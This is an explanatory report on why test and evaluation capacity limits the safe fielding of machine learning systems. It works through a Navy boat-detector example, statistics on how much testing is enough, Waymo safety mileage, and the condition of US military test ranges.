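# Evaluation capacity as a limit on the safe fielding of machine learning systems

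## What does it take to test a machine learning system before it is fielded?

Test and evaluation means running a system under chosen conditions and judging what the results mean for its use. Armed forces, regulators and manufacturers do this before fielding a system, which means putting it into military or civil service. Machine learning makes the work harder because at least part of a learned system's behavior comes from training on data, whereas all of older software's behavior came from rules that engineers wrote and people could check. Evaluation capacity is the people, places, data, computing, access, time and methods available for testing machine learning systems and judging the results. A shortage of it could matter wherever failure can kill or do widespread harm, including in weapons, medical devices, cars and the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether such a shortage is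 what limits safe fielding is a separate and harder question.

A warship's camera system gives an idea of the work involved. In October 2026 the US Navy awarded Applied Intuition a production contract to put a learned vessel detector on five destroyers (Naval Today, *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech*, 2026). The system uses images from shipboard cameras and infrared sensors to find and classify vessels, and it alerts the bridge crew when one is on a dangerous course. An earlier prototype had collected thousands of hours of training data. The article mentions no test results, but that is ordinary for contract news and doesn't suggest that the Navy skipped testing.

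SPEIR, a related system with a more military purpose, is an all-round camera and infrared system with AI target recognition. L3Harris' *Shipboard Panoramic Electro-Optic Infrared (SPEIR)* (2025), the maker's own description, lists fast attack craft among its targets. Wilson (2025) reported in *L3Harris' SPEIR passive sensor system scheduled for destroyer installation in 2027* that company executives expected the first operational unit aboard a destroyer that year.

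Suppose a detector of this kind is used only to pick out small attack boats among fishing boats, pleasure craft and waves, and a Navy official must decide whether crews may rely on it. People could die aboard the ship if the detector misses an attack boat, or aboard a fishing boat if it raises a false alarm.

### What the testers need

The Pentagon set out its advice to government test teams in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). For the boat detector, that advice comes to roughly this list:

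- People who know how small boats attack, people who understand how developers train models, and ordinary sailors to use the detector. Engineers and hand-picked crews are poor stand-ins for the sailors.
- A test range, here a stretch of instrumented water where boats can safely rush a ship while someone records where each boat really was. Simulation can do part of the work, once someone has checked it against the sea.
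- Independent test data, meaning images that the developers never used to train or tune the model. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing and can reserve some of that for outsiders. The split needs care: if frames from one afternoon's recording land in both piles, the test will flatter the model.
- Computing, to rerun the model over recorded footage and to try it on hardware that fits the ship's limits on space, power and cooling.
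- Access to the model and its training data. The government gets this only if the contract provides for it, and standard clauses on "data" and "software" may cover neither. Contractors may regard both as trade secrets.
- Time, which is hard to schedule because developers usually train several models in succession before one is good enough.
- A method for judging the results.

Judging the results is harder than it sounds. Imagine a detector that flags 95 percent of attack boats and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If a ship meets 10,000 vessels and 10 of them are hostile, the detector will flag nine or ten attackers and about 100 harmless boats. Roughly nine alerts in ten are false, and a crew may soon stop looking up. The Department of Defense makes a similar point with a hypothetical chemical-weapons detector: if developers earn their money only by catching attacks, training will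 push up the false alarms, possibly until the device is useless on a real mission. No standard score settles how many false alarms one missed boat is worth. Commanders have to decide that, and testers have to check that the developers trained the model toward the same answer. (How many trials a team needs before it can trust either percentage is a matter of statistics.)

### Who does the testing

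Developmental testing looks for faults and checks that the system meets its specifications while engineers are still building it. Contractors, university laboratories and the Navy's warfare centers do most of this testing for ships, according to *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Developmental testing uses up hardware as well as staff time. The SPEIR contract required two complete development models, one for formal qualification and one for a test site on land, plus a partial third for environmental testing, according to Naval News's *SPEIR to improve passive situational awareness and ship self-defense* (2023).

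In operational test, typical users run the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. For the boat detector, fleet sailors would use it on watch at sea as boats approach them. The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force conducts these trials. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is outside the Navy, must approve the test plan beforehand and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the director describes the office's mission as ensuring adequate testing and providing independent evaluations.

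A National Academies committee told the US Air Force in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the line between developmental and operational testing blurs with learned systems. Developers keep changing the model, and they want realistic data from the start. Some trials take place on real voyages. Marine Link reported that the US Coast Guard's research center was evaluating a computer vision detector aboard the cutter *Campbell*, installed ahead of a deployment. A deployment provides real weather and traffic at little extra cost, but testers can't arrange an encounter with an attack boat.

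A red team tries to make the system fail. Ordinary trials measure average performance fairly well, but they can miss a learned model's worst failures, which may occur under conditions between the ones testers chose. The red team searches for these failures, using each attempt to guide the next. Against the boat detector, it might paint a hull in odd patterns, approach out of the sun's glare, or have a computer search for small changes to an image that make the detector miss a boat. Government testers or outside specialists do this work, often with automated tools. According to the Department of Defense, those tools all depend on having an accredited simulation, so a team without one cannot start just by buying the software.

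An assurance case is a structured argument, based on the evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. The stated use might be alerting a bridge crew in coastal waters by day, and might expressly exclude aiming a gun. The developer or program office normally writes the case, and a separate authority judges it. In the Pentagon's process, sailors may not take part in operational testing until a safety evaluator, typically the test manager, has signed a safety release based partly on the assurance case. According to the guidebook, testers should also expect a further review just before fielding, under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It is less clear how far that directive applies to a camera that only raises alerts.

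### Why a learned detector is harder to test

Testers can check ordinary software against a written specification, but nobody can fully specify what an attack boat looks like. Although the Navy can require detection at a certain range, only the training examples define which pixels count as a boat seen bow-on at dusk, half hidden by a swell. The National Academies committee called it a "fundamental and persistent challenge" to know what requirements to test an AI system against.

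Because training examples take the place of a specification, a model may perform badly in conditions the examples don't cover. A detector trained on clear summer footage, for instance, may do badly in dust haze. Testers can miss this problem if their footage comes from the same clear summer, because the detector will look fine. The Department of Defense warns that a badly trained system can appear effective when the test data are as unrealistic as the training data.

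Unfamiliar conditions pose a problem for testers of machine learning systems that testers of physical machines rarely face. Aircraft testers fly a limited set of speeds and altitudes and infer the rest, because behavior between those points mostly changes smoothly and physics predicts where it will not, as near the speed of sound. Most learned models have no comparable theory. A tiny change in the input can flip the output, and the conditions that cause failures may be scattered among ones that look routine. Even a dirty camera lens might be enough. UxSAI, a group that works on autonomy for unmanned systems, wrote in *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), which asked developers for better maritime detectors, that computer vision "rarely performs as intended". This is a buyer's complaint rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with these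 weaknesses.

The Department of Defense concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Comprehensive testing here means describing the whole range of conditions in which a system will operate, testing some points in that range, and reasoning from those points to the rest. Tests are still useful without this, but testers can't generalize as easily from a few good results. Conventional software can also fail abruptly, and the National Academies committee held that the basic engineering principles behind earlier Air Force systems apply equally to AI.

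The destroyers' new detector will receive updates over the air, without a return to port, and the crews will keep collecting data to improve it. Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the version tested. Performance can also drift without an update when the traffic or the weather changes. The detector therefore needs testers for as long as it is in service, and the Department of Defense advises programs to keep and fund test teams and facilities that they might otherwise cut back or close after fielding.

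Engineers can reduce these risks through runtime assurance, which pairs the model with a simpler, more dependable fallback and a monitor that selects which one to use at any moment. On a ship, the fallback might be a human lookout. This should make the system safer, but testers must also check the monitor, the handover, and whether a lookout is ready to take over after three hours with nothing to do.

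### Waiting, or fielding on thin evidence

AI therefore requires a larger test effort, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that many programs lack the time, money or personnel for it. This is evidence of a shortage, but it does not show that the shortage is a binding constraint, meaning one whose easing would improve the outcome when easing other shortages would not.

Suppose the Navy has too few days on the range. It can delay the detector until the range is free, leaving ships without a useful tool for some months, or it can install the detector after a short trial on land and let crews discover at sea whatever the trial missed. Delay shows up in slipped schedules and backlogs. Thin testing may not show up until something goes wrong, so anyone who looks only for queues will miss it.

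A system can also be deployed while its testing is delayed. Initial operational testing of the aircraft carrier *Ford* began in August 2022 and stretched to March 2025, and GAO reported that it might not finish until fiscal year 2027 because of the carrier's deployment schedule. GAO warns more generally that late testing can leave sailors to learn a new vessel's limits in exercises or on its first deployment. An aircraft carrier is very different from a learned detector, but testing a detector on a Navy ship would compete for the same crews and days at sea. Hiring more testers would probably not have helped with the *Ford*, because the ship itself was unavailable.

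It helps to ask what would change if a shortage went away, because some resources are useful only in combination, and fixing one shortage may just expose the next. Ten more analysts on the boat detector's team would not bring the decision any sooner if the range has no free days until spring, and they would have little to analyze if the contractor will not release the model.

### Three explanations for inadequate testing

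A shortage of testing capacity is one possible reason that a learned system enters service without adequate testing, or is held back for lack of it. In that case, sound methods exist and officials would insist on them, but there are too few testers, ranges or test days. A National Academies committee reported in 2023 that the Air Force had no service-wide cadre of AI experts or infrastructure for testing AI-enabled autonomous systems, and mostly improvised. GAO found in 2026 that the Navy had no clear plan to replace the aging remote-controlled ship on which it tests defenses against missiles. If capacity is the limit, more money and hiring should shorten the queues and make the tests more thorough.

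The problem may instead be that the methods do not work yet. More testers could then run more trials and still not know whether the detector is fit for the Gulf in August. The Department of Defense reports this problem separately from the lack of staff and money. It cites the view of the Pentagon's own AI office that current methods are insufficient because they assume that a few test points can predict performance elsewhere. Methods are also part of evaluation capacity, so a lack of methods can mean two things. A Navy team that has never learned a known technique has a capacity problem, which a training course would fix. If nobody has a technique that works, only research will help, and even the best-funded test teams should be struggling.

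The remaining possibility is that testers are competent and their methods decent, but weak authority or weak incentives leave the decision-maker free to proceed without them. GAO describes how a Navy program manager pays for most of a ship's testing and also answers for its cost and schedule, so every extra trial comes out of the manager's own budget. DOT&E approves test plans and reports its findings, but other officials decide whether to field a system. In the Air Force, the National Academies committee judged that the chief of AI test and operations lacked the authority to make the changes the committee thought necessary. Where this explanation holds, more testers would mostly produce more reports that nobody has to act on. The signs would be systems in service despite unresolved test findings, or test facilities standing idle while untested systems are fielded.

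These explanations are hard to separate because each can produce the symptoms of another. Poor methods raise the number of trials a team needs, which makes the same staff look too small. A manager who does not have to test will not ask for testers, and an auditor who finds too few of them a few years later concludes that the shortage caused the lack of testing.

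## How much testing does a learned system need?

Suppose the Navy will let crews rely on the boat detector only if it misses fewer than one attack boat in a thousand. Testers send boats at the ship one after another, and the detector catches every one. The testers need to know when they can stop.

Call the true chance of a miss p. The detector catches one boat with probability 1 − p, and if the runs are independent it catches n boats in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A bad detector can therefore pass by luck. Testers who want 95 percent confidence choose n so that a detector with miss rate p would come through with a clean record no more than 5 percent of the time:

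(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For one miss in a thousand, the exact answer is 2,995 runs. At ten runs a day, that is 300 days on the range. The weaker claim that the detector misses fewer than one boat in twenty needs only 59 runs.

The 95 percent describes the test, not the probability that the detector is good enough. That probability also depends on how likely the detector was to be good enough before anyone tested it.

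The rule can also reject good systems. A detector that misses one boat in 3,000, a third of the rate the Navy allowed, still has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one in 2,995 runs. Even at one miss in 10,000, the chance is 26 percent.

After one miss, the testers must ask how often a bad detector would miss once or not at all, and the number of runs required rises from 2,995 to 4,742. They should decide how many misses to allow before the first run. A team that plans 2,995 runs and extends the trial only after seeing a miss gives the detector two chances to pass, so one that misses exactly one boat in a thousand will pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. These results also hold only if the engineers leave the model unchanged after the miss, which they may be reluctant to do.

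### Road deaths and flight software

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (three divided by the 2013 rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

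That only shows that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 20 percent better takes about 5 billion miles by RAND's method, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Death rates that close are hard to tell apart without counting many deaths, and a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would have about 43 over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the industry would need new methods of testing, and that regulations would have to adapt as evidence came in.

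The table applies the same arithmetic to both examples.

| Failures seen | Multiple of 1/p | Runs to show under 1 missed boat in 1,000 | Miles to show under 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2,995 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,742 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | about 6,300 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | about 7,750 | 711 million |

Aircraft control software has a far stricter target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one failure every ten billion hours. A single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even 10,000 units running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, so nobody can show by testing that software meets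 this requirement.

Butler and Finelli found that testing would still take far too long even if engineers fixed bugs as they found them and used a statistical model to extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a model to test data from six programs, and it predicted that finding the last bug that stood between each program and the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. For a slower system that takes one input a minute, with tests running a thousand times faster than real use and a target ten times looser, finding the last bug would still take 19 to 66 years.

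None of this depends on machine learning, but makers of conventional software have other ways to gain assurance, such as verifying the design against its requirements. Zhao and colleagues point out that most of the established methods cannot be used for machine learning, which pushes developers toward operational testing where it can prove least. The software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

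### What 271 million driverless miles can support

RAND's figure of 275 million miles no longer looks out of reach. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo's strongest reported result is that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. Those figures imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The table shows how to allow for such a small count. Three crashes are reasonably consistent with a true expectation of up to 7.75, which would still be a reduction of about 87 percent. (This treats the human figure as exact, which it isn't.) For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82 percent,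 based on much larger counts.

In its own study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction in crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

The mileage supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the surface streets of these cities. That average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so it is an easy standard to beat. But Waymo also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles in which its cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. I expect Waymo's cars would still have fewer injury crashes under most other reasonable benchmarks.

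Waymo's record does not yet support a claim about deaths. The company says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. RAND's requirement of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. If one of the three or so serious crashes was fatal, the requirement rises to 435 million. The national death rate also covers highways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

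The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the data would weaken the statistics, a common practice in vehicle safety research. But the pooled figure is an average over past releases and may not reflect the latest one, which passengers ride in. By Waymo's count, the fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so a single unchanged version would need about 16 months to reach 275 million. Pooling can also hide differences between places. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the Insurance Institute's overall result.

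Waymo collected this evidence by carrying passengers without a driver, so the evidence could not have informed the original decision to do so. The company describes the mileage data as a check after deployment and uses a safety case to decide whether each release is ready. A Navy team could not do even the later check for attack boats. A destroyer on patrol passes thousands of harmless vessels, which would soon give good statistics on false alarms, but it might go years without meeting an attacker.

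### Why 3,000 images can be worth 144

Real attackers are rare, so the testers have to stage attacks on the range, and they will want as many images as possible from each. Say they run 30 sorties, keep 100 images from each, and the detector spots the boat in all 3,000. The zero-failure rule seems to put the miss rate below 0.1 percent.

The rule assumes independent trials, though, and images from one sortie share the same boat, light, sea and camera. If the detector finds the boat in one image, it will probably find it in the next. Suppose the correlation between results within a sortie is 0.2, on a scale where 0 means that the images are independent and 1 means that they all succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by the "design effect":

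1 + (100 − 1) × 0.2 = 20.8, and 3,000 / 20.8 ≈ 144

The 3,000 images give about as much information as 144 independent ones. The testers can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 2 percent (3/144), a limit twenty times higher than they thought.

A concrete case gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the images taken in haze and none of the others. A sortie with a hundred images in haze would almost certainly include a miss, so 30 sorties without a miss were almost certainly all free of haze. By the zero-failure rule, haze could still affect up to about 10 percent of sorties. The detector would miss a fifth of the images from those sorties, or up to about 2 percent of all images.

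The correction is a rule of thumb. If the miss rate varied more smoothly from one sortie to the next, the same correlation of 0.2 could give a bound nearer 0.7 percent. Testers can't tell from a record with no misses which bound is right, because they need misses to estimate the correlation. They have to take the correlation from earlier trials or assume it.

Collecting more images per sortie barely helps. With a correlation of 0.2, a sortie is never worth more than five independent images, however long the cameras run, so 30 sorties are worth at most 150. Reaching 2,995 independent images takes at least 599 sorties. Ten images from each of 839 sorties would do as well as 100 images from each of 623. Testing is limited here by the number of days at sea in varied weather, which extra computing and extra labelers cannot replace.

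### Ways to need fewer trials

Assessors who already have good reason to trust a system should need less new evidence. Bayesian statistics formalizes this. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can honestly state a full prior for a new learned system, so the assessor has to invent some of the details, and when failures are rare, those details can determine the conclusion.

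Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to get around this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent confident that this car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver." Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favorable result. If there have been no deaths, that prior assigns 90 percent probability to the car being exactly a hundred times safer than a human driver and 10 percent to it being barely worse than one, because a barely worse car is the unsafe car hardest to tell from a safe one.

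An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence has odds of 9:1. Reaching 95 percent means odds of 19:1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. That takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence has to raise the odds from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes 476 million miles.

Prior confidence therefore reduces the required testing by about 200 million miles, but someone has to justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Putting one death into their formula raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, far more than the 435 million that the classical rule requires. The prior allowed for an almost perfect car, and a death would be very unlikely with such a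 car, so it is strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

Records that don't distinguish between types of failure can make an assessor too optimistic about how much more testing a system needs after it fails. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. In one scenario, the monitor fails once after a very long run without failures. An assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred can need a thousand times more new evidence to recover the lost confidence than one who knows only that the monitor failed. Under weaker prior assumptions, no amount of new evidence is enough to restore the better-informed assessor's confidence.

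Salako and Muhammad also examined what happens when an assessor isn't sure that the trials are independent. As failure-free trials accumulate, the worst-case confidence at first rises but eventually falls, because a very long run without failures starts to look like a long spell of easy conditions.

Simulation attacks the problem from another side, by making trials cheap. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, when it had driven about 20 million on public roads. A million clean runs in a simulator put the failure rate in the simulator below three in a million. To say the same of the sea, the testers must assume that the simulator reproduces whatever makes the detector fail. If it gets one encounter in a thousand wrong, perhaps because it renders spray badly, no number of simulated runs can rule out a miss rate of one in a thousand. (Military simulators are also facilities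 that someone has to build and check.)

Simulation can provide useful evidence about fatal crashes that no one could ethically collect on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But the test only covers crashes that humans had, and a learned driver might have different ones.

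Targeted test design saves trials by concentrating them where failures are likely. Suppose 2 percent of attacks come bow-on at dusk, and the engineers are sure that the detector misses boats only then. To show an overall miss rate below one in a thousand, they need only show a miss rate below 5 percent at dusk, which takes 59 runs instead of 2,995. This works only if the 2 percent is right and the detector never misses at other times, and engineers can seldom be that sure about a learned system. If the detector also misses boats in the glare at noon, the 59 runs at dusk will not reveal it.

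Companies that test autonomous cars with safety drivers record disengagements, when the human takes over. These are far more frequent than crashes, but Zhao and colleagues argue against using them in place of crashes as a measure of safety. The count depends partly on the driver, who may take over out of nervousness when there is no danger or miss real danger through inattention. As the car improves, its driver may also come to trust it and pay less attention, so disengagements could fall even if the risk has not.

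### When old results carry over to a new version

Retraining a model can improve its average performance and still break something that used to work. A team that tested the model before retraining therefore has to decide how much of that evidence applies to the new version.

Zhao and colleagues worked out an example that starts from the 69 million death-free miles above. Version B needs no new miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than version A, 19 million if the assessor is 99 percent certain, and 170 million at 80 percent. The last figure is more than version A needed, because the assessor had strong reasons to believe in version A but knows only that version B is probably no worse. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

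How much testing an updated system needs depends almost entirely on how well the team can support the claim that it is no worse than the previous version. A good record of past updates is weak support, because a new update can make the system worse even if earlier ones improved it. An unchanged backup system is better support, although a retrained model may fail in new ways that the backup wasn't designed to catch.

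For the boat detector, the easiest check is to run the old and new versions over the same recorded footage. The earlier evaluation still holds wherever their outputs agree, so people need to review only the differences. This uses no range time, but it covers only what the cameras recorded, and the footage stops being independent once developers have tuned the model against it. The check is harder for a car because braking changes what happens next, so the recording no longer applies and someone has to simulate the rest.

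### From trials to a queue

The amount of testing each system needs determines how many systems a team can handle. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any real test organization.

A team that averages a month per evaluation can complete 12 a year. Suppose requests arrive at random and some evaluations take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from request to result is one year divided by the spare capacity, which is the number of evaluations the team could do in a year minus the number requested. With 10 requests a year, the spare capacity is 2 and the average time is six months, five of them spent waiting. With 11 requests, the average time doubles to a year, even though the team still has some idle time.

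More predictable evaluation times would help. If every evaluation took exactly a month, the averages would fall to about three and a half and six and a half months.

If the 10 requests are for 10 learned systems, and each system also has two updates a year that need full tests, the team faces 30 evaluations a year and can do 12. The backlog grows by 18 a year, so the average wait keeps rising. To bring the average wait back to six months, the team would need to be able to complete 32 evaluations a year, nearly three times its present capacity.

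Better methods could also reduce much of the load. If the team could show that old results mostly carry over, so that each update took a twentieth of a full evaluation, the 20 updates would add only one evaluation's worth of work a year. The load would be 11, which the existing team could just about manage. At a tenth each, the load would be 12, the team's full capacity, and the queue would still tend to grow. An auditor who looked only at the backlog of 18 would report a shortage of testers, even though a sound way to test updates might be the cheaper remedy.

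## Do US military test ranges and test data suit AI systems?

A military test range provides a cleared stretch of land, sea or air, along with targets, mock enemies, radio frequencies, recording instruments, and safety staff who can stop a trial. The Air Force designed its test infrastructure for physical weapons, according to Federal News Network's coverage of the National Academies study.

A range of that kind can test the boat detector reasonably well, because the detector only alerts a crew and doesn't steer anything. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged existing test processes "generally adequate" for software that recognizes major military targets in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). It reasoned that these targets and the sensors used to detect them change slowly, and that good training data exist. Attack boats are less stable targets because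 speedboats are easy to repaint, but the bigger difficulties arise when software takes control, as it would if the Navy installed the same detector on an uncrewed patrol boat whose software decides when to approach a suspicious vessel.

### Why autonomy strains a range

Range safety staff normally work out in advance where a vehicle or weapon could end up and keep people out of that area. A boat that chooses its own course could end up anywhere within its fuel range. Testers can add an independent device that cuts the engine at the edge of a set area, and an operator who can stop the boat, but then they learn less about how the boat would behave without these safeguards.

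DOT&E reviews the state of the ranges every year. In *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2022, it wrote that range control and range safety systems would need updating for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, particularly where crewed and uncrewed vehicles work together. The Navy has dealt with a similar restriction. Safety rules forbid flying target missiles straight at a crewed ship, so the Navy flies them at the remote-controlled former destroyer whose replacement is now in doubt.

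Realistic trials also need airspace and radio spectrum. Uncrewed vehicles often rely on radio links and satellite navigation, and an enemy would try to jam both. In its fiscal 2024 review, DOT&E reported that the Pentagon could not jam GPS frequently or at several ranges at once, sometimes because of Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules. The government has also been selling commercial 5G companies frequencies that the ranges use. For fiscal 2025, DOT&E reported that modern weapons need far more airspace than the ranges have, and that the ranges need help negotiating for more with the FAA and industry.

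When the patrol boat turns the wrong way, testers need to know where every vessel was, what the software detected, and what command it then issued, all timed by synchronized clocks. An attack boat at 40 knots covers about 10 meters in half a second, so a small timing error can make a correct detection look like a miss. DOT&E found in fiscal 2024 that the quality of position data varied between ranges, and sometimes between vehicles in the same trial, which made it hard to reconstruct aircraft tests. A year later, DOT&E asked for tools that would consistently collect position data together with "bus data", the messages that pass between a vehicle's onboard systems. Those messages would show what the detector sent to the steering software, but not why it produced that output, unless the developer had built in more detailed logging.

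The opponents have to be realistic too. A target for a radar test can be a cheap hull with reflectors that return the right echo, but a learned camera detector may respond to details nobody considered, such as a target boat's remote-control mast, and might therefore spot the target more easily than a real attacker. Real attackers would also learn what makes the patrol boat hesitate and do it again, which a target following a script can't do. DOT&E's fiscal 2023 list of needs included faster small boats for live-fire tests. By fiscal 2025, the office was asking for accredited stand-ins for swarms of uncrewed boats and aircraft, for use in testing shipboard lasers.

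Testing is harder when several autonomous machines act together. Ten patrol boats form 45 pairs that could collide or pass each other bad information, and retraining the model they share may change how all ten behave. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E asked the ranges to invest in safe areas where groups of uncrewed systems could operate, with allocated spectrum, up-to-date mock opponents, and instruments that capture the effect on the mission. The office did not say how many such areas exist or how many the services need.

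### "Ready or willing"

In August 2023, nearly 100 specialists at a DOT&E-led workshop on AI testing concluded that, as a matter of policy, none of the national ranges was "ready or willing" to test fully autonomous systems realistically. *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems* (DiNardo, 2024) reported that testing was moving away from the 23 bases that make up the Pentagon's major ranges and toward portable kits.

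This was a workshop's opinion and did not rest on a measured inventory of the ranges. It also covers only some testing, because much useful testing is neither fully autonomous nor fully realistic. The Air Force, for example, tests AI piloting on the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a human pilot aboard who can take over. A range can accept that aircraft under much the same rules as any other. The workshop's complaint applies to the next step, when nobody is aboard and the software makes its own decisions against a live opponent.

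"Ready" and "willing" also describe different problems. A range that isn't ready lacks equipment. Even at a range with all the equipment it needs, the commander may be unwilling to allow a test, because he or she would have to answer for an accident and gains little by accepting the risk. The phrase "as a matter of policy" suggests that much of the problem was unwillingness, which new radars would not fix.

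A portable kit of instruments and test software makes sense for recording data wherever the system already is, such as at a training exercise. The Pentagon is doing something similar on a larger scale with SkyRange, which uses modified Global Hawk drones to carry instruments. But a kit can't supply a cleared stretch of sea, permission to jam GPS, or an opposing force that fights back.

### What changed from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2025

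Congress gave the Pentagon's test organizations an extra $798 million in fiscal 2022. About $423 million was for laboratories and ranges that test hypersonic missiles, directed energy weapons (such as lasers), space systems, targets, and use of the radio spectrum. The other $375 million was for realistic threats for testing the newest fighter aircraft. DOT&E listed none of the money as being for AI or autonomy, although in the same review it named both as areas with unmet needs in data, software, computing networks and simulation. Some of the new targets and instruments may still help AI tests.

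The clearest progress toward closing a gap has been in replacing two aging ships that track missile tests, a need that has little to do with AI. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2024 that the Missile Defense Agency lacked the money to replace them. Congress then provided $530 million in fiscal 2025, enough for one ship and part of the other. The agency expects the replacements to be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031, so closing a gap can take five years or more even after Congress funds the work.

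Progress on AI testing has mostly come through individual projects. By fiscal 2024, the Navy had a simulation framework for testing autonomous systems, the Army had a program on robotic vehicles, and a set of data tools called CHEETAS had helped testers of B-52 upgrades and hypersonic weapons move data faster. DOT&E also wrote that test agencies needed more education about which AI test tools existed and how to use them. Training courses would meet that need better than construction would.

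The fiscal 2024 review had a section on AI and autonomy, and the fiscal 2025 review has none. But in both years DOT&E asked, in nearly the same words, for a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, and it requested better data infrastructure in all four reviews. The missing section therefore doesn't mean that the services had met these needs.

These reviews list what an oversight office wants, with little indication of how much it wants each item. By contrast, the Navy and Air Force described their test funding for fiscal 2022 as balanced and adequate. The Marine Corps' test agency also reported adequate funding, but it cited the infrastructure, tools and workforce for evaluating AI as an example of a range limitation. DOT&E said it lacked the detailed information to check the services' reports. The office has a reason to ask for more and the services have a reason to defend the budgets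 they submitted, so neither account establishes how large the shortage is.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) tried to answer this question with a study of national AI test infrastructure, known as NAITIC. The study was supposed to compare the supply of test facilities with the demand from AI programs and identify the gaps. According to the National Academies, the study's primary conclusion was that no evidence-based analysis of those gaps existed for either supply or demand.

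For fiscal 2023, DOT&E planned a "data dashboard" of existing and required range capabilities. It does not appear in the next three yearly reviews. In August 2024, the Defense Science Board was still recommending that the Pentagon produce an annual assessment of its capacity to test AI.

A National Academies committee was more definite about the Air Force in 2023. It found that the service lacked the simulation architectures, synthetic environments, computing power and digital twins (computer models of particular physical systems) to support advanced AI systems. Eglin Air Force Base had started to build a digital version of its surrounding air and ground ranges, and in 2022 it had become home to a joint proving ground for autonomy and AI. The committee still expected Air Force leaders to substantially underestimate the cost of modernizing.

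### Mixing real boats with simulated ones

If testers can't safely stage an attack by forty boats on a range, they can stage part of it and simulate the rest. The military calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. Live forces are real people using real equipment. Virtual forces are real people operating simulators, and constructive forces are ones a computer generates and controls. For the patrol boat, testers might put the real boat in an empty stretch of sea, have a sailor ashore steer a simulated attacker, and use a program to simulate thirty-nine fishing boats.

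The Air Force and Navy already do something like this with aircraft, using a method called Open-Air Battle Shaping. Real aircraft fly against real ground threats while computer models calculate whether each simulated shot would have hit. The system then removes the aircraft and threats that were hit from the fight in real time. DOT&E wants the services to extend the method to surface vessels and autonomous systems.

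When testers feed simulated boats into a real boat that uses machine learning, the point where they insert the simulation determines which parts of the system they test. They can send the steering software a ready-made message that a vessel is 800 meters away on a certain bearing, which tests the boat's decisions but skips the camera and the learned detector. Or they can insert a picture of an attacker into the camera feed, which tests the detector too. The detector must then react to the picture as it would to a real boat, and a picture that convinces a person may not be good enough for that.

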